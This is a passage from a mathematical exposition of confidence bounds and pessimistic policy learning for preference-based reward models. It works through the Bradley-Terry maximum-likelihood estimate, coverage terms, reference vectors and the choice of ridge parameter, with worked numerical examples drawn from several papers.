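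The tail bound applies as before, with the rank of Σ in place of d. Shah and colleagues prove their result in this form, without a ridge term, and use a connected comparison graph to make Δ perpendicular to the null space. That requirement is unnecessary here because the gradient lies in the range of Σ, so the bound holds whatever the null space contains. Strictly, the Σ-weighted length is a seminorm, because it can be zero for a nonzero vector.

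Adding λ‖Δ‖² ≤ 4λB² afterwards gives ‖Δ‖²_M ≤ 3A + 4λB². This proof of the lemma is shorter and gives the better constant C = 2.

The longer argument can still be worth using, because it allows the effective dimension to replace the rank. In the earlier example of 4,096 features with halving eigenvalues, with B = 1 and 8,000 comparisons, the ridge-free argument bounds ‖Δ‖_Σ by 11.8, which is useless because the assumptions already imply a bound of 4. The argument with λ = 0.001 bounds ‖Δ‖_M by 0.71. Since ‖Δ‖_Σ is never larger than ‖Δ‖_M, λ gives a tighter bound here even when only ‖Δ‖_Σ matters.

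Shah and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on the rate d/n in general once n is large enough relative to the trace of Σ†, so neither route can. Zhu and colleagues appeal to the same argument for their lemma.

### A worked radius

Take L = B = 1, d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, and set C = 1 for illustration. Then γ = 0.105, log(1/δ) = 3.0 and

A = 13.0 / (0.0110 × 10,000) = 0.118.

The radius before the ridge contribution is √0.118 = 0.343. It responds very differently to different changes:

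| Change to the example | Radius |
|---|---|
| None (λ close to 0) | 0.343 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.358 |
| δ = 0.001 | 0.392 |
| d = 100 | 0.967 |
| n = 40,000 | 0.172 |

Making failure fifty times rarer costs 14 per cent. Halving the radius takes four times as many comparisons.

‖Δ‖²_Σ is the average of (Δᵀx)² over the data, so a radius of 0.343 means that the estimated reward gaps for the compared pairs are off by 0.343 in root mean square. For an evenly matched pair, an error of that size would give a predicted win rate of 58 per cent.

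The weights are harder to estimate precisely. When λ is negligible, the confidence set extends 0.343/√μ either side of the estimate along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ. The ten eigenvalues average at most 0.4, so even the best-balanced data allow an error of 0.54 along each eigenvector, even though the whole parameter vector has length at most 1. C = 1 is also optimistic, since the ridge-free argument with all its constants gives 0.49 instead of 0.343. Much of the width comes from 1/γ², which is about 91 here.

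### What the proof assumes about rewards and choices

The calculation needs E[y] = σ(θ*ᵀx) for every pair. That requires the reward to be linear in φ and the preference probabilities to follow the Bradley-Terry curve. If either condition fails, the label errors no longer average to zero.

Most of the proof still holds, but it now bounds the distance from θ̂ to a different vector, θ°, which minimises the expected loss on the compared pairs among parameter vectors within the norm bound. To first order, moving from θ° towards any other allowed vector cannot reduce the expected loss, so only the randomness in the labels pushes θ̂ away from θ°. As data accumulate, the confidence set shrinks towards θ°, whether or not the rewards θ° gives are close to the true ones.

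For example, suppose that annotators like jokes in accurate responses, where a joke adds 1 to the reward, and dislike them in wrong responses, where a joke subtracts 1. The model has a single weight for humour. If 90 per cent of the humour comparisons involve accurate responses, the funny response wins 68 per cent of them and the fitted weight tends to 0.78. If 90 per cent involve wrong responses, the weight tends to −0.78. Either way, more comparisons in the same proportions narrow the confidence set, and nothing in the set indicates a problem.

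Using the wrong choice curve distorts the scale in a similar way. The Thurstone model, an older alternative to Bradley-Terry, uses the normal distribution in place of the logistic function. Under it, reward gaps of 1 and 2 produce win rates of 84 and 98 per cent. In a logistic model, those rates correspond to gaps of 1.67 and 3.76. If one feature difference is exactly twice the other, no single weight can produce both gaps.

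Shah and colleagues tested their theory with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who compared areas of circles, ages of people in photographs and distances between cities. Each of the three experiments had 140 workers, split among five designs, or ways of choosing which pairs to compare. The ranking of the designs broadly matched the theory, though Shah and colleagues warn that a misspecified model can make such predictions inaccurate on real data. The experiments compared designs with one another, so they do not show whether a confidence set of a given radius contains the true parameters as often as it should.

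For rewards that are not linear in θ, Zhu and colleagues replace λB² in the lemma with (λ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)B², where α₁ bounds the gradient of the reward with respect to θ and α₂ bounds its second derivative. In the worked example, with α₁ = 1, even α₂ = 0.01 adds 0.105 under the square root, nearly as much as the whole statistical term. This addition does not shrink as n grows, and Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove it. Their Σ also consists of reward gradients at θ*. Because θ* is unknown, an analyst could not compute the confidence set exactly.

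### What it assumes about B and the labels

The proof uses the norm bound B three times: to place θ* in the set over which the MLE maximises the likelihood, to limit how flat the logistic function can be, and to cap the error in null directions. The data do not supply B. If B is too small, the estimate again converges to some θ° instead of θ*. If B is too large, the radius grows quickly. In the worked example, setting B = 2 raises it from 0.343 to 2.04.

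A sensible value depends on the task. In separate experiments by Shah and colleagues, workers got 6 per cent of the circle comparisons wrong, and 40 per cent when comparing the number of spelling mistakes in two texts. If Bradley-Terry holds, being right 94 per cent of the time requires at least one reward gap of 2.75 or more, which is too large for L = B = 1. Removing the bound doesn't solve the problem, because Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows without limit as B does, since win rates very close to 0 or 1 are too hard to estimate.

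The last premise is that the labels are independent given the pairs. Copied or shared judgements violate it. If a dataset of 10,000 labels consists of 2,000 judgements recorded five times each, n should be 2,000 and the radius 0.77, not 0.343. Training the feature map on the same labels also violates the premise, because each x then depends on the label errors it multiplies.

### Pairs chosen after seeing earlier labels

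A dataset that is fixed by the time the learner receives it may have been gathered adaptively. Its compilers may have looked at the first labels before choosing the next pairs, or sampled new responses from a model trained on those labels. Each label error may still average to zero given everything that came before it, but K now depends on the label errors, and the inequality of Hsu and colleagues requires a fixed matrix.

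This is an easy mistake to make. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, name three earlier papers that made it in analysing bandit algorithms, which choose each action in the light of past rewards. Their own bound allows any dependence of x on the past. In the notation used here, with nλ fixed before the data arrive, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

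‖g‖²_{M⁻¹} ≤ (R²/n)·[log(det(Σ + λI) / det(λI)) + 2 log(1/δ)].

The determinant of a matrix is the product of its eigenvalues, so the first term in the brackets equals

log(1 + μ₁/λ) + … + log(1 + μ_d/λ).

This sum replaces the effective dimension and is never smaller than it. A direction with μ = λ contributes 0.69 instead of 0.50, and one with μ = 1,000λ contributes 6.9 instead of 1.0. The calculus steps stay the same because they hold for any labels and any pairs. In the worked example, with λ = 0.001 and all ten eigenvalues equal to 0.4, the factor multiplying R²/n rises from 26.9 to 65.9, and the radius grows by a little over half. With a fixed ridge on the summed matrix, the log-determinant grows like d·log n.

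The name "self-normalised" refers to the fact that the matrix that scales the gradient consists of the same random vectors as the gradient. A companion paper by the same authors, *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), has a short proof. Take R = 1 and let S = ε₁x₁ + … + εₙxₙ. For any fixed vector v, the quantity

exp(vᵀS − ½n·vᵀΣv)

has an expected value of at most 1, because each new comparison multiplies it by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1. The proof then averages this quantity over vectors v drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance I/(nλ). The average works out as

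√(det(λI) / det(Σ + λI))·exp(½n·‖g‖²_{M⁻¹}),

and its expected value is still at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

The normal distribution in this proof exists only if λ is positive, and for adaptive data no other proof can avoid a ridge in general. *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) constructs a rule for choosing each x from the earlier errors, where the errors are fair coin flips and there are at least two features. Under that rule the expected value of ‖g‖²_{Σ†} does not shrink as n grows, so the ridge-free argument that works for pairs fixed in advance gives no useful bound.

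## From the confidence set to a policy guarantee

A learner with a confidence set can judge each policy by the least favourable reward in the set. Write φ̄(π) for the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives, v for a fixed reference vector, M for Σ + λI, and ρ for the confidence radius. The pessimistic value of π is

Ĵ(π) = the minimum of θᵀ(φ̄(π) − v) over every θ in the confidence set.

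The pessimistic MLE of Zhu and colleagues centres the set on the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ and returns the policy with the highest Ĵ. For now, v can be zero.

### The penalty for uncertainty

Let w = φ̄(π) − v, and write any θ in the set as θ̂ + Δ, with ‖Δ‖_M ≤ ρ. Its value is θ̂ᵀw + Δᵀw. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, Δᵀw is at least −ρ‖w‖_{M⁻¹}, and Δ = −ρM⁻¹w/‖w‖_{M⁻¹} attains that minimum. Over the whole ellipsoid, then, the worst value is

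θ̂ᵀw − ρ·‖w‖_{M⁻¹}.

A policy's worst value is its estimated value minus the confidence radius times the policy's uncertainty. In the accuracy and humour example, with ρ = 0.5 and a negligible λ, the worst values are 0.48 for the accurate, dull response and −1.40 for the funny, wrong one, which are the lower ends of the earlier intervals.

Zhu and colleagues write the minimum and this closed form as equal, but they also restrict the set to vectors of length at most B. The two are equal only if the worst θ in the ellipsoid meets that restriction. With B = 2 and ρ = 0.5 it does, because the worst weights for the funny response are (0.99, −1.40), a vector of length 1.71. With ρ = 1 the closed form gives 1.10 − 5 = −3.90, but no vector of length 2 has a humour weight below −2, and the true minimum is about −1.99. In general the closed form is a lower bound on the minimum. (The sum-zero condition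 that Zhu and colleagues impose shrinks the set further, with the same effect.)

The closed form is easier to compute, but it can be far too cautious when λ is small. It may lead us to reject a policy whose well-tested advantages outweigh the worst loss the norm bound allows in an untested direction. Zhou and colleagues use the minimum directly. The guarantee below holds for both versions.

### Where the rule comes from

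Pessimism of this kind comes from offline reinforcement learning with numerical rewards. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) trace a learned policy's loss to errors in the estimated values. Errors about the best policy's actions cause what they call intrinsic uncertainty, which no method can remove. Errors about the learned policy's actions cause spurious correlation, their name for the bias from picking the actions with the highest estimates.

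Their example has a single state, and the learner averages each action's observed rewards, which have noise of variance 1. Suppose one action has 100 observations, and another has one observation and a true reward 0.5 lower. The greedy policy picks the worse action in 31 per cent of datasets. If both actions had 100 observations, it would do so in about 0.02 per cent.

Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty from every estimated value. With high probability, the penalty must be at least as large as the estimation error for all states and actions at once. They prove that the loss is then at most twice the penalty that the best policy would incur, so the bound does not depend on errors about other actions. For linear problems, their penalty is a multiple of the norm of φ(s, a), weighted by the inverse of a ridge-regularised matrix. Online algorithms add this quantity instead of subtracting it,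 to encourage exploration. Jin and colleagues set the ridge to 1 on the summed matrix, which is equivalent to λ = 1/n on the averaged one.

Zhu and colleagues build the matrix from feature differences instead of features, and penalise the policy's average feature vector instead of each action separately. Averaging first can only reduce the penalty. If two equally common prompts have responses with features v + w and v − w, the average offset from v is zero, and so is the penalty. The zero penalty is correct because the average reward relative to v is zero under every θ.

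The smaller penalty makes the policy harder to find, because the response chosen for one prompt changes the average and therefore the penalty for every other choice. The learner cannot optimise one prompt at a time. Penalising each response separately would make that possible, and the same proof would work with the average of the individual uncertainties in place of the uncertainty of the average.

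### Three differences

Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues bounds the loss of the pessimistic policy π̂. Let J(π) = θ*ᵀ(φ̄(π) − v) be the true value relative to v. Subtracting v shifts every policy's value equally, so the sub-optimality is J(π*) − J(π̂). Adding and subtracting pessimistic values gives

SubOpt(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The difference Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most zero because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value. The difference Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) is at most zero whenever θ* is in the confidence set, since a minimum over the set cannot exceed the value at θ*. That leaves J(π*) − Ĵ(π*), the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy. Both θ* and the worst θ lie within ρ of θ̂, so they are at most 2ρ apart in the M-weighted norm, and Cauchy-Schwarz gives

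SubOpt(π̂) ≤ 2ρ·‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_{M⁻¹}.

The inequality holds whenever the set contains θ*, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. The norm on the right is the coverage term, which is small if the annotators' comparisons tested the directions in which the best policy differs from v.

The greedy policy maximises θ̂ᵀ(φ̄(π) − v) instead of Ĵ(π), so the difference for π̂ can be positive, and bounding it requires the data to cover whichever policy the learner picks. With pessimism, the data need to cover only π*.

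The theorem has C where its proof gives 2C. The factor of 2 doesn't change the rate, but it matters when computing the bound, and Zhou and colleagues keep it. The proof also works with any other policy in place of π*. So if the data cover the best policy badly but a slightly worse one well, the learner's loss is at most the difference in value between those two policies plus the bound for the well-covered one.

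Because π* is unknown, its coverage term can't be computed exactly. Zhou and colleagues bound it with a relative condition number κ. For each direction in feature space, they take the average squared feature difference between the target and reference policies' responses and divide it by the same average for two responses from the policy that generated the data; κ is the largest such ratio. If λ is at least of order (d/n)·log(n/δ), the coverage term is at most √(3dκ). However, κ is infinite if the target and the reference differ in a direction in which the data policy's responses never differ.

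### The reference vector

Zhu and colleagues explain v using two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), where Σ has 0 and 1 on its diagonal. With v = 0, the uncertainty of the first response is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which is about 10 at λ = 0.01 and about 100 at λ = 0.0001. It grows without limit as λ approaches 0, even though the comparisons are exactly those needed to choose between the two responses. With v = (1, 0), the uncertainty is 1/√(1 + λ), which never exceeds 1.

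Setting v = 0 requires estimating the absolute reward of a response, which comparisons cannot reveal. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a reference reward for the same reason.

Subtracting a constant vector v does not change the greedy policy, but it can change the pessimistic policy because v also enters the penalty. Zhu and colleagues' claim that the subtraction leaves the resulting policy unchanged is therefore not true of the pessimistic policy. At λ = 0.01, the uncertainties in their example are as follows.

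| Reference vector v | Uncertainty of (1, 1) | Uncertainty of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10.05 | 10.00 |
| (1, 0) | 0.995 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.995 |

With v = (0, 0) the two penalties nearly cancel, and the pessimistic rule almost coincides with the greedy one. With v = (1, 0) the learner picks the response (1, 1) only if its estimated advantage exceeds 0.995ρ. With v = (1, 1) the roles are reversed, and (1, 0) is the response that needs a large enough estimated advantage. The reference vector therefore acts as a default that the learner leaves only when it has sufficient evidence.

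As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data. With many prompts this can fail, because that vector includes the features of one particular prompt. Those features do not cancel against the average prompt's features, and the difference lies in the null space of Σ. The average feature vector of a reference policy on the same prompts avoids the problem, because every policy faces the same prompts, so the prompt features cancel.

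Zhan and colleagues observe that the coverage term is zero when the target policy is the reference policy, so the learned policy is at least as good as the reference whenever θ* is in the confidence set, however poor the data are. They recommend using as the reference the distribution that generated one of the two responses in each pair, so that the learned policy does no worse than that distribution.

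In the earlier example with ten features and 10,000 comparisons, the radius with all its constants was 0.49. Suppose the data are as balanced as possible, with every eigenvalue equal to 0.4, and the best policy's average features are one unit from the reference policy's. The coverage term is then 1/√0.4 = 1.58, and the bound on the loss is about 1.6. But with B = 1 the best policy can beat the reference by at most 1, and the learned policy is guaranteed to be no worse than the reference, so its loss is already at most 1. The bound improves on this only above about 24,000 comparisons, and it falls to 0.1 at about 2.4 million.

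### One unlucky label

To separate greedy from pessimistic learning, Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four actions, in which one feature is zero for every action. The true parameter is θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Annotators compare actions 1 and 2 in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and actions 2 and 3 in the last. Only the last comparison gives information about the first feature's weight.

Action 3's reward is one unit higher than action 2's, but action 2 wins their single comparison with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. If it does, nothing else in the data contradicts that label, so only the norm bound, B = 2, keeps the estimate of the first weight finite. The table is for n = 101 and assumes that action 1 won 52 of its 100 comparisons with action 2, about the number expected under θ*. The uncertainties are for v = 0.

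| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Uncertainty, λ = 0.01 | Uncertainty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 2.08 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 2.00 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The greedy policy picks action 1 and loses one unit of reward compared with action 4. Since the unlucky label has probability 0.27, the expected loss is at least 0.27, and more comparisons of actions 1 and 2 do not reduce it. The estimate nevertheless converges in the Σ-weighted norm. Its error of 3 in the first weight has a weighted length of 3/√101 = 0.30, which shrinks as n grows even though the error itself does not.

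Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the greedy policy's expected loss for every n > 1, but one step of the proof assumes n > 500, using the large number of comparisons to show that the second weight stays moderate. This step is hardly needed, because once action 2 has won, a positive first weight puts action 1 above action 4 and action 2 above action 3, whatever the second weight is. With only the norm bound on θ, the first weight is always positive in this case. Under the sum-zero condition it could turn negative, but only if action 1 won more than 80 per cent of its comparisons with action 2.

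Pessimism avoids the large loss. At λ = 0.01, any radius above 0.29 makes the pessimistic values of actions 1 and 2 negative, so the learner falls back on action 3 and loses only 0.1. At λ = 1, the radius must exceed 2.0 to have the same effect, because the large ridge obscures most of the difference between one comparison and a hundred.

The lemma's radius does grow with λ, which creates another problem. At λ = 1 and B = 2 the radius is at least 2 even with C = 1, so the penalty on action 4 is at least 1.4. Its true reward is only 0.1, so the learner does not choose action 4 even with unlimited data. To find the best action eventually, the learner must shrink λ as n grows.

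The choice of v matters just as much here. Setting v = 0 makes action 3 the default, since its features are all zero. The rule of thumb is to set v to the most common feature vector in the data, which belongs to action 2 because it takes part in every comparison. The uncertainties at λ = 0.01 then become 1.0 for action 1, 0 for action 2, 7.1 for action 3 and 7.2 for action 4. A radius above about 0.3 now makes the learner pick action 1 or 2 even when the decisive label is correct, which loses at least one unit and makes pessimism worse than greedy selection in this example.

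Zhu and colleagues also simulated the example, with n ranging from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size. As n grew, the estimation error in the weighted norm and the pessimistic policy's loss both fell, but the greedy policy's loss did not. With v = 0 and the lemma's constants, however, pessimism would rank action 4 above action 3 only after roughly 50 million comparisons. The improvement within 500 comparisons therefore suggests that the simulation used a much smaller radius.

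The simulation confirms the theorem on the instance built to prove it, so it is weak evidence about ordinary datasets. That instance has only one decisive comparison, however large n grows. If 1 per cent of the comparisons were decisive instead, a dataset of 10,000 would contain 100 of them, action 2 would almost never win the majority, and the greedy policy would nearly always avoid actions 1 and 2.

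### What no offline learner can avoid

The upper bound is a radius times a coverage term, and lower bounds show that some such product is unavoidable. Zhu and colleagues prove that every learner, pessimistic or not, incurs a loss of order Λ√(d/n) on at least one problem whose coverage term, with v = 0 and no ridge, is at most Λ.

Their construction has d/3 equally common prompts with three responses each. The third response has a feature vector of zero and serves as a baseline. Annotators compare the second response with the baseline in most cases, and the first response with it in a fraction 2/Λ² of cases. On each prompt, the first response is better or worse than the second by a small gap Δ, and only the rare comparisons can show which.

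With d = 30, Λ = 5 and n = 9 million, each of the 10 prompts gets 900,000 comparisons, of which 72,000 involve the first response. The learner can use these to estimate that response's reward only to within about 0.0075. The proof sets Δ = Λ√(d/(3n)), which is 0.0053 here, so the learner will often choose wrongly, and each mistake lowers the reward by Δ. Doubling Λ would leave a quarter as many useful comparisons and double the gap that the learner could miss.

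The sample size in this illustration has to be large. Theorem 3.10 requires n to be of order dΛ², but the proof also needs Δ below 1/(6d) to keep the weights within B = 1, which means n must be above 12d³Λ². With d = 30 and Λ = 5, n must exceed 8.1 million.

The upper and lower bounds depend on n, d and Λ in the same way, so Zhu and colleagues call the pessimistic MLE optimal up to a constant factor. That factor can be large. In the illustration, the upper bound with its constants is about 0.24, or about 45 times Δ. Part of the gap between the bounds comes from the factor 1/γ in the radius, which the lower bound lacks. Both bounds are for the worst case, so a learner may do much better on a particular dataset.

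A more recent lower bound compares offline learning with learning that collects new labels as it goes. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study a single prompt with d responses, each with its own feature. The learner receives n labelled pairs sampled from a fixed base policy and must recover the best policy under a KL penalty. They define coverage C as a ratio of variances: how much more the features vary under the target policy than under the base policy, in the worst direction. (It is therefore comparable to Λ², not to Λ.)

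In the hard cases, the base policy gives nearly all its probability to one response, so the other d − 1 responses seldom appear in the data, while the target policy spreads its probability almost evenly. Kim and colleagues prove that for every purely offline method, the worst-case sum of absolute errors in the policy's parameters is then at least of order d√(C/n). For a given d, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε thus grows like C/ε².

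A learner that can sample from its own updated policy improves on this rate. After a large enough first batch, the policy is closer to the target, so its samples cover the target better and the next batch is more informative. Kim and colleagues show that the amount of data such a learner needs, as a multiple of C, grows like log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, that is about 5 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. Pessimism cannot close this gap because it only changes how the learner uses a fixed dataset.

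### Why long-run action values resist pessimism

So far, each response has been a single action with no later consequences. An agent that acts repeatedly, such as a robot or an assistant in a long conversation, must account for future states. For such an agent, annotators can compare either whole sequences of actions or single actions.

The argument still works when people compare whole sequences, because each sequence has a feature vector and a total reward, but the coverage requirement is stricter. Let C now be the largest ratio between the best policy's probability of a sequence and the data's. Zhan and colleagues prove that, for large n, every learner can lose an amount of order √((C − 1)/n). They also show that if the data only cover each step separately, the worst-case loss need not shrink as n grows, even when the total reward is a sum over steps. The ratios can multiply across steps,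 so a ratio of 2 at each of 10 steps can become 1,024 for the whole sequence.

When annotators compare single actions, they are assumed to judge each one by Q*, the total reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. If Q* is linear in the features, Zhu and colleagues obtain the same confidence bound as before, with Q* in place of the reward. But pessimism requires a lower bound on the value of each candidate policy. A bound on Q* does not provide this, because a policy's value depends on the actions that policy takes later.

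Suppose an assistant that asks a clarifying question earns a total reward of 1 if it then uses the answer and 0 if it ignores it. Q* for asking is 1, and the confidence set might give a lower bound of 0.8 on Q*. But a policy that asks and then ignores the answer has value 0, so 0.8 is not a lower bound on that policy's value. In the proof above, Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) could then be positive even with θ* in the set. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the greedy policy works if Σ covers all directions well, and that introducing pessimism is hard if Σ does not.

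Zhan and colleagues get a guarantee here without pessimism. Their learner estimates how far each action falls short of the best one and picks greedily. They assume a soft margin, meaning that near-ties between the best action and a worse one are rare in the states the best policy visits. The data must cover those states and the best policy's actions, and one response in each pair should come from a distribution that gives every action some probability. This is less than full coverage, because the data need not cover states that the best policy never visits, but it is more than Theorem 3.2 requires.

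Another approach is to estimate the reward of each step, which lets the learner evaluate any policy. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, do this from a record of one person's choices and the states that followed, rather than from paired comparisons. They assume that the person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value, as that person sees it. The learner estimates these values by maximum likelihood. It then subtracts the discounted value of the next state and fits a ridge regression to the differences to estimate the one-step reward. It runs the pessimistic algorithm of Jin and colleagues on the estimated rewards.

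Li and colleagues need the data to cover only the best policy, as in Theorem 3.2. They fix the missing zero point by assuming that one action has value zero in every state. But their bound on the squared error of the estimated values contains a factor of e²ᴴ for a task of H steps, which is already about 22,000 for five steps.

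## How to choose the ridge parameter

The policy guarantee multiplies a confidence radius by a coverage term. A larger λ widens the radius, because the term λB² sits under the square root, but it shrinks the coverage term, because λ is added to every eigenvalue of Σ. The guarantee holds for any positive λ fixed in advance, so the analyst can look for the value that minimises the product.

### One direction at a time

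Take a policy whose average features differ from the reference vector v by one unit along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue μ. Leaving out the constant C, the square of the radius times the coverage term is

h(λ) = (A + λB²) / (μ + λ).

The derivative of this single-direction bound is (μB² − A)/(μ + λ)², whose sign doesn't depend on λ. If μ is above A/B², the bound rises with λ, so the best choice is λ = 0, which gives A/μ. If μ is below A/B², the bound falls as λ grows, so the best λ is infinite, and the bound approaches B², which the norm bound implies without any data.

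The table shows h(λ) for A = 0.01 and B = 1. In the earlier example with ten features, A reaches 0.01 at about 118,000 comparisons.

| Eigenvalue μ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1 |
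| 0 | infinite | 11 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1 |

The same λ applies to every direction, and most values in the table give a loose bound in at least one. At λ = 0.001, the bound for the null direction is 11 times the best possible, and at λ = 1, the bound for the best-tested direction is about 50 times the best possible. The exception is λ = A/B² = 0.01, where no bound exceeds twice the best possible.

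### The choice λ = A/B²

Zhu and colleagues recommend this value in their Remark 3.4 and state that it is optimal up to a constant factor. (As printed, their formula has a bracket in the wrong place, which would make λ larger than d.) The proof is short. For μ > 0, h(λ) can be written as

h(λ) = [μ·(A/μ) + λ·B²] / (μ + λ),

a weighted average of A/μ and B² with weights μ and λ. It can never be below the smaller of the two. At λ = A/B² it equals

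2 / (μ/A + 1/B²),

the harmonic mean of A/μ and B². The denominator is at least as large as either of its terms, so the harmonic mean is at most 2·min(A/μ, B²). In a null direction the value is exactly 2B². The loss bound itself is the square root of h, so it is at most √2, or 1.41, times the best.

The factor of 2 also holds for policies that differ from v in several directions at once. If w = φ̄(π) − v has components w₁, …, w_d along the eigenvectors, the squared bound is the sum of the terms wⱼ²hⱼ(λ), and the factor of 2 holds for each term. The rule's squared bound is therefore within a factor of 2 of the best achievable with a different λ for each eigenvector.

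With λ = cA/B², the squared bound is up to 1 + c times the best in well-tested directions and 1 + 1/c times the best in null directions. The larger of these factors is smallest at c = 1. At c = 0.1 they are 1.1 and 11, which may still suit an analyst who expects the good policies to stay within well-tested directions.

The data constrain a direction's weight more tightly than the norm bound does only when the direction's effective number of comparisons, nμ, exceeds (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²B²). This threshold is about 1,180 comparisons with ten features, L = B = 1 and δ = 0.05.

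With thousands of features, the rule gives a very large λ unless the effective dimension replaces d. The earlier example has 4,096 features whose eigenvalues halve from 2 downwards, with B = 1 and 8,000 comparisons. Using d gives λ = 46, far above every eigenvalue, so the bound is no better than the norm bound. With the effective dimension, A depends on λ, and the analyst can solve λB² = A(λ) numerically. The left side rises with λ and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution, which is about 0.09 in this example.

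The solution, λ₀, still gives a bound within a factor of 2 of the bound at the best λ in every direction. The ridge and statistical parts of the bound are equal at λ₀, so h(λ₀) = 2λ₀B²/(μ + λ₀) = 2A(λ₀)/(μ + λ₀). For any larger λ, the ridge part, λB²/(μ + λ), is at least its value at λ₀, which is half of h(λ₀). For any smaller λ, the statistical part, A(λ)/(μ + λ), is at least its value at λ₀, which is also half of h(λ₀).

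### Two constraints in one ellipsoid

The analyst knows two things about the error Δ = θ̂ − θ*. The comparisons limit its Σ-weighted length to some ρ₀, where the ridge-free argument gives ρ₀² = 3A. The norm bound limits its ordinary length to 2B. Together the two constraints confine Δ to the overlap of a data ellipsoid and a ball. Multiplying the squared ball constraint by λ and adding it to the squared data constraint gives

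‖Δ‖²_{Σ+λI} ≤ ρ₀² + 4λB²,

a single ellipsoid that contains the overlap. *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) makes the same move explicitly. Its confidence sets start as a ball intersected with an ellipsoid, and it relaxes them to a pure ellipsoid, with the same 4λB², because that is easier to implement and analyse.

Merging the constraints seems to discard information, but for a given vector w the best λ discards none. The worst error for w is the largest value of wᵀΔ that both constraints permit. Give the data constraint a multiplier α/2 and the ball a multiplier β/2. For any non-negative multipliers, the worst error is at most the maximum over all Δ of

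wᵀΔ + (α/2)(ρ₀² − ΔᵀΣΔ) + (β/2)(4B² − ΔᵀΔ).

The maximum is at Δ = (αΣ + βI)⁻¹w. Writing β = αλ and M = Σ + λI, its value is

½·[‖w‖²_{M⁻¹}/α + α(ρ₀² + 4λB²)].

The best α for a given λ reduces this to √(ρ₀² + 4λB²)·‖w‖_{M⁻¹}, which is the ridge bound, so every λ gives an upper bound on the worst error. Both constraints are convex and Δ = 0 satisfies both strictly, so by convex duality the smallest of these bounds, over all λ from zero to infinity inclusive, equals the worst error. Here λ is the relative weight of the two constraints.

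An intermediate λ can be best when the policy differs from v along both tested and null directions. Suppose Σ has eigenvalues 1 and 0, ρ₀ is 0.1 and 2B is 1, and the policy differs from v by 1 along the tested direction (eigenvalue 1) and by 0.05 along the null direction (eigenvalue 0). The worst error under both constraints is 0.150. The ridge bound is 0.51 at λ = 0.0001, 0.150 at λ = 0.005 and 0.71 at λ = 1. The general rule λ = ρ₀²/(4B²) sets λ to 0.01 here and gives a bound of 0.157, about 5 per cent above the minimum.

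Zhu and colleagues suggest minimising the policy bound over λ as an alternative to the formula. The learner can't do this directly, because the bound involves the unknown best policy π*. It can, however, drop λ altogether and judge each policy by the worst θ that satisfies both ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ ≤ ρ₀ and ‖θ‖ ≤ B. On the event that θ* satisfies them too, θ* and the worst θ are at most 2ρ₀ apart in the Σ-weighted norm and at most 2B apart in ordinary length. The duality argument then bounds the loss by

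2·√(ρ₀² + λB²)·‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_{M⁻¹}

for whichever λ makes this smallest, although the learner never computes that λ. The 4 in front of λB² has also gone, because the argument compares θ* with the worst θ directly instead of going through θ̂. The drawback is computational. Each policy's value is now the solution of a small convex problem with two constraints, where the single ellipsoid has a closed form.

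### When the ridge can be zero

Zhu and colleagues say their guarantee also holds at λ = 0 if Σ is invertible or if every allowed parameter vector is perpendicular to the null space of Σ. With one feature per response, the second condition holds if the scores sum to zero and the comparison graph is connected.

A guarantee for a particular target policy needs only the weaker condition that φ̄(π*) − v lies in the span of the compared feature differences. The null part of the error then contributes nothing to Δᵀw, and Cauchy-Schwarz gives |Δᵀw| ≤ ‖Δ‖_Σ·‖w‖_{Σ†}. For example, if annotators compared only A with B, the guarantee without a ridge covers a policy that picks A when the reference picks B, but not one that picks C. The learner must still keep the norm bound in its confidence set, because policies outside the span would otherwise have no finite worst-case value.

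A valid bound can still be loose. If Σ is invertible but one eigenvalue is 0.001, the table gives a bound of 10 at λ = 0, ten times what the norm bound alone implies.

### The floor under a fixed ridge

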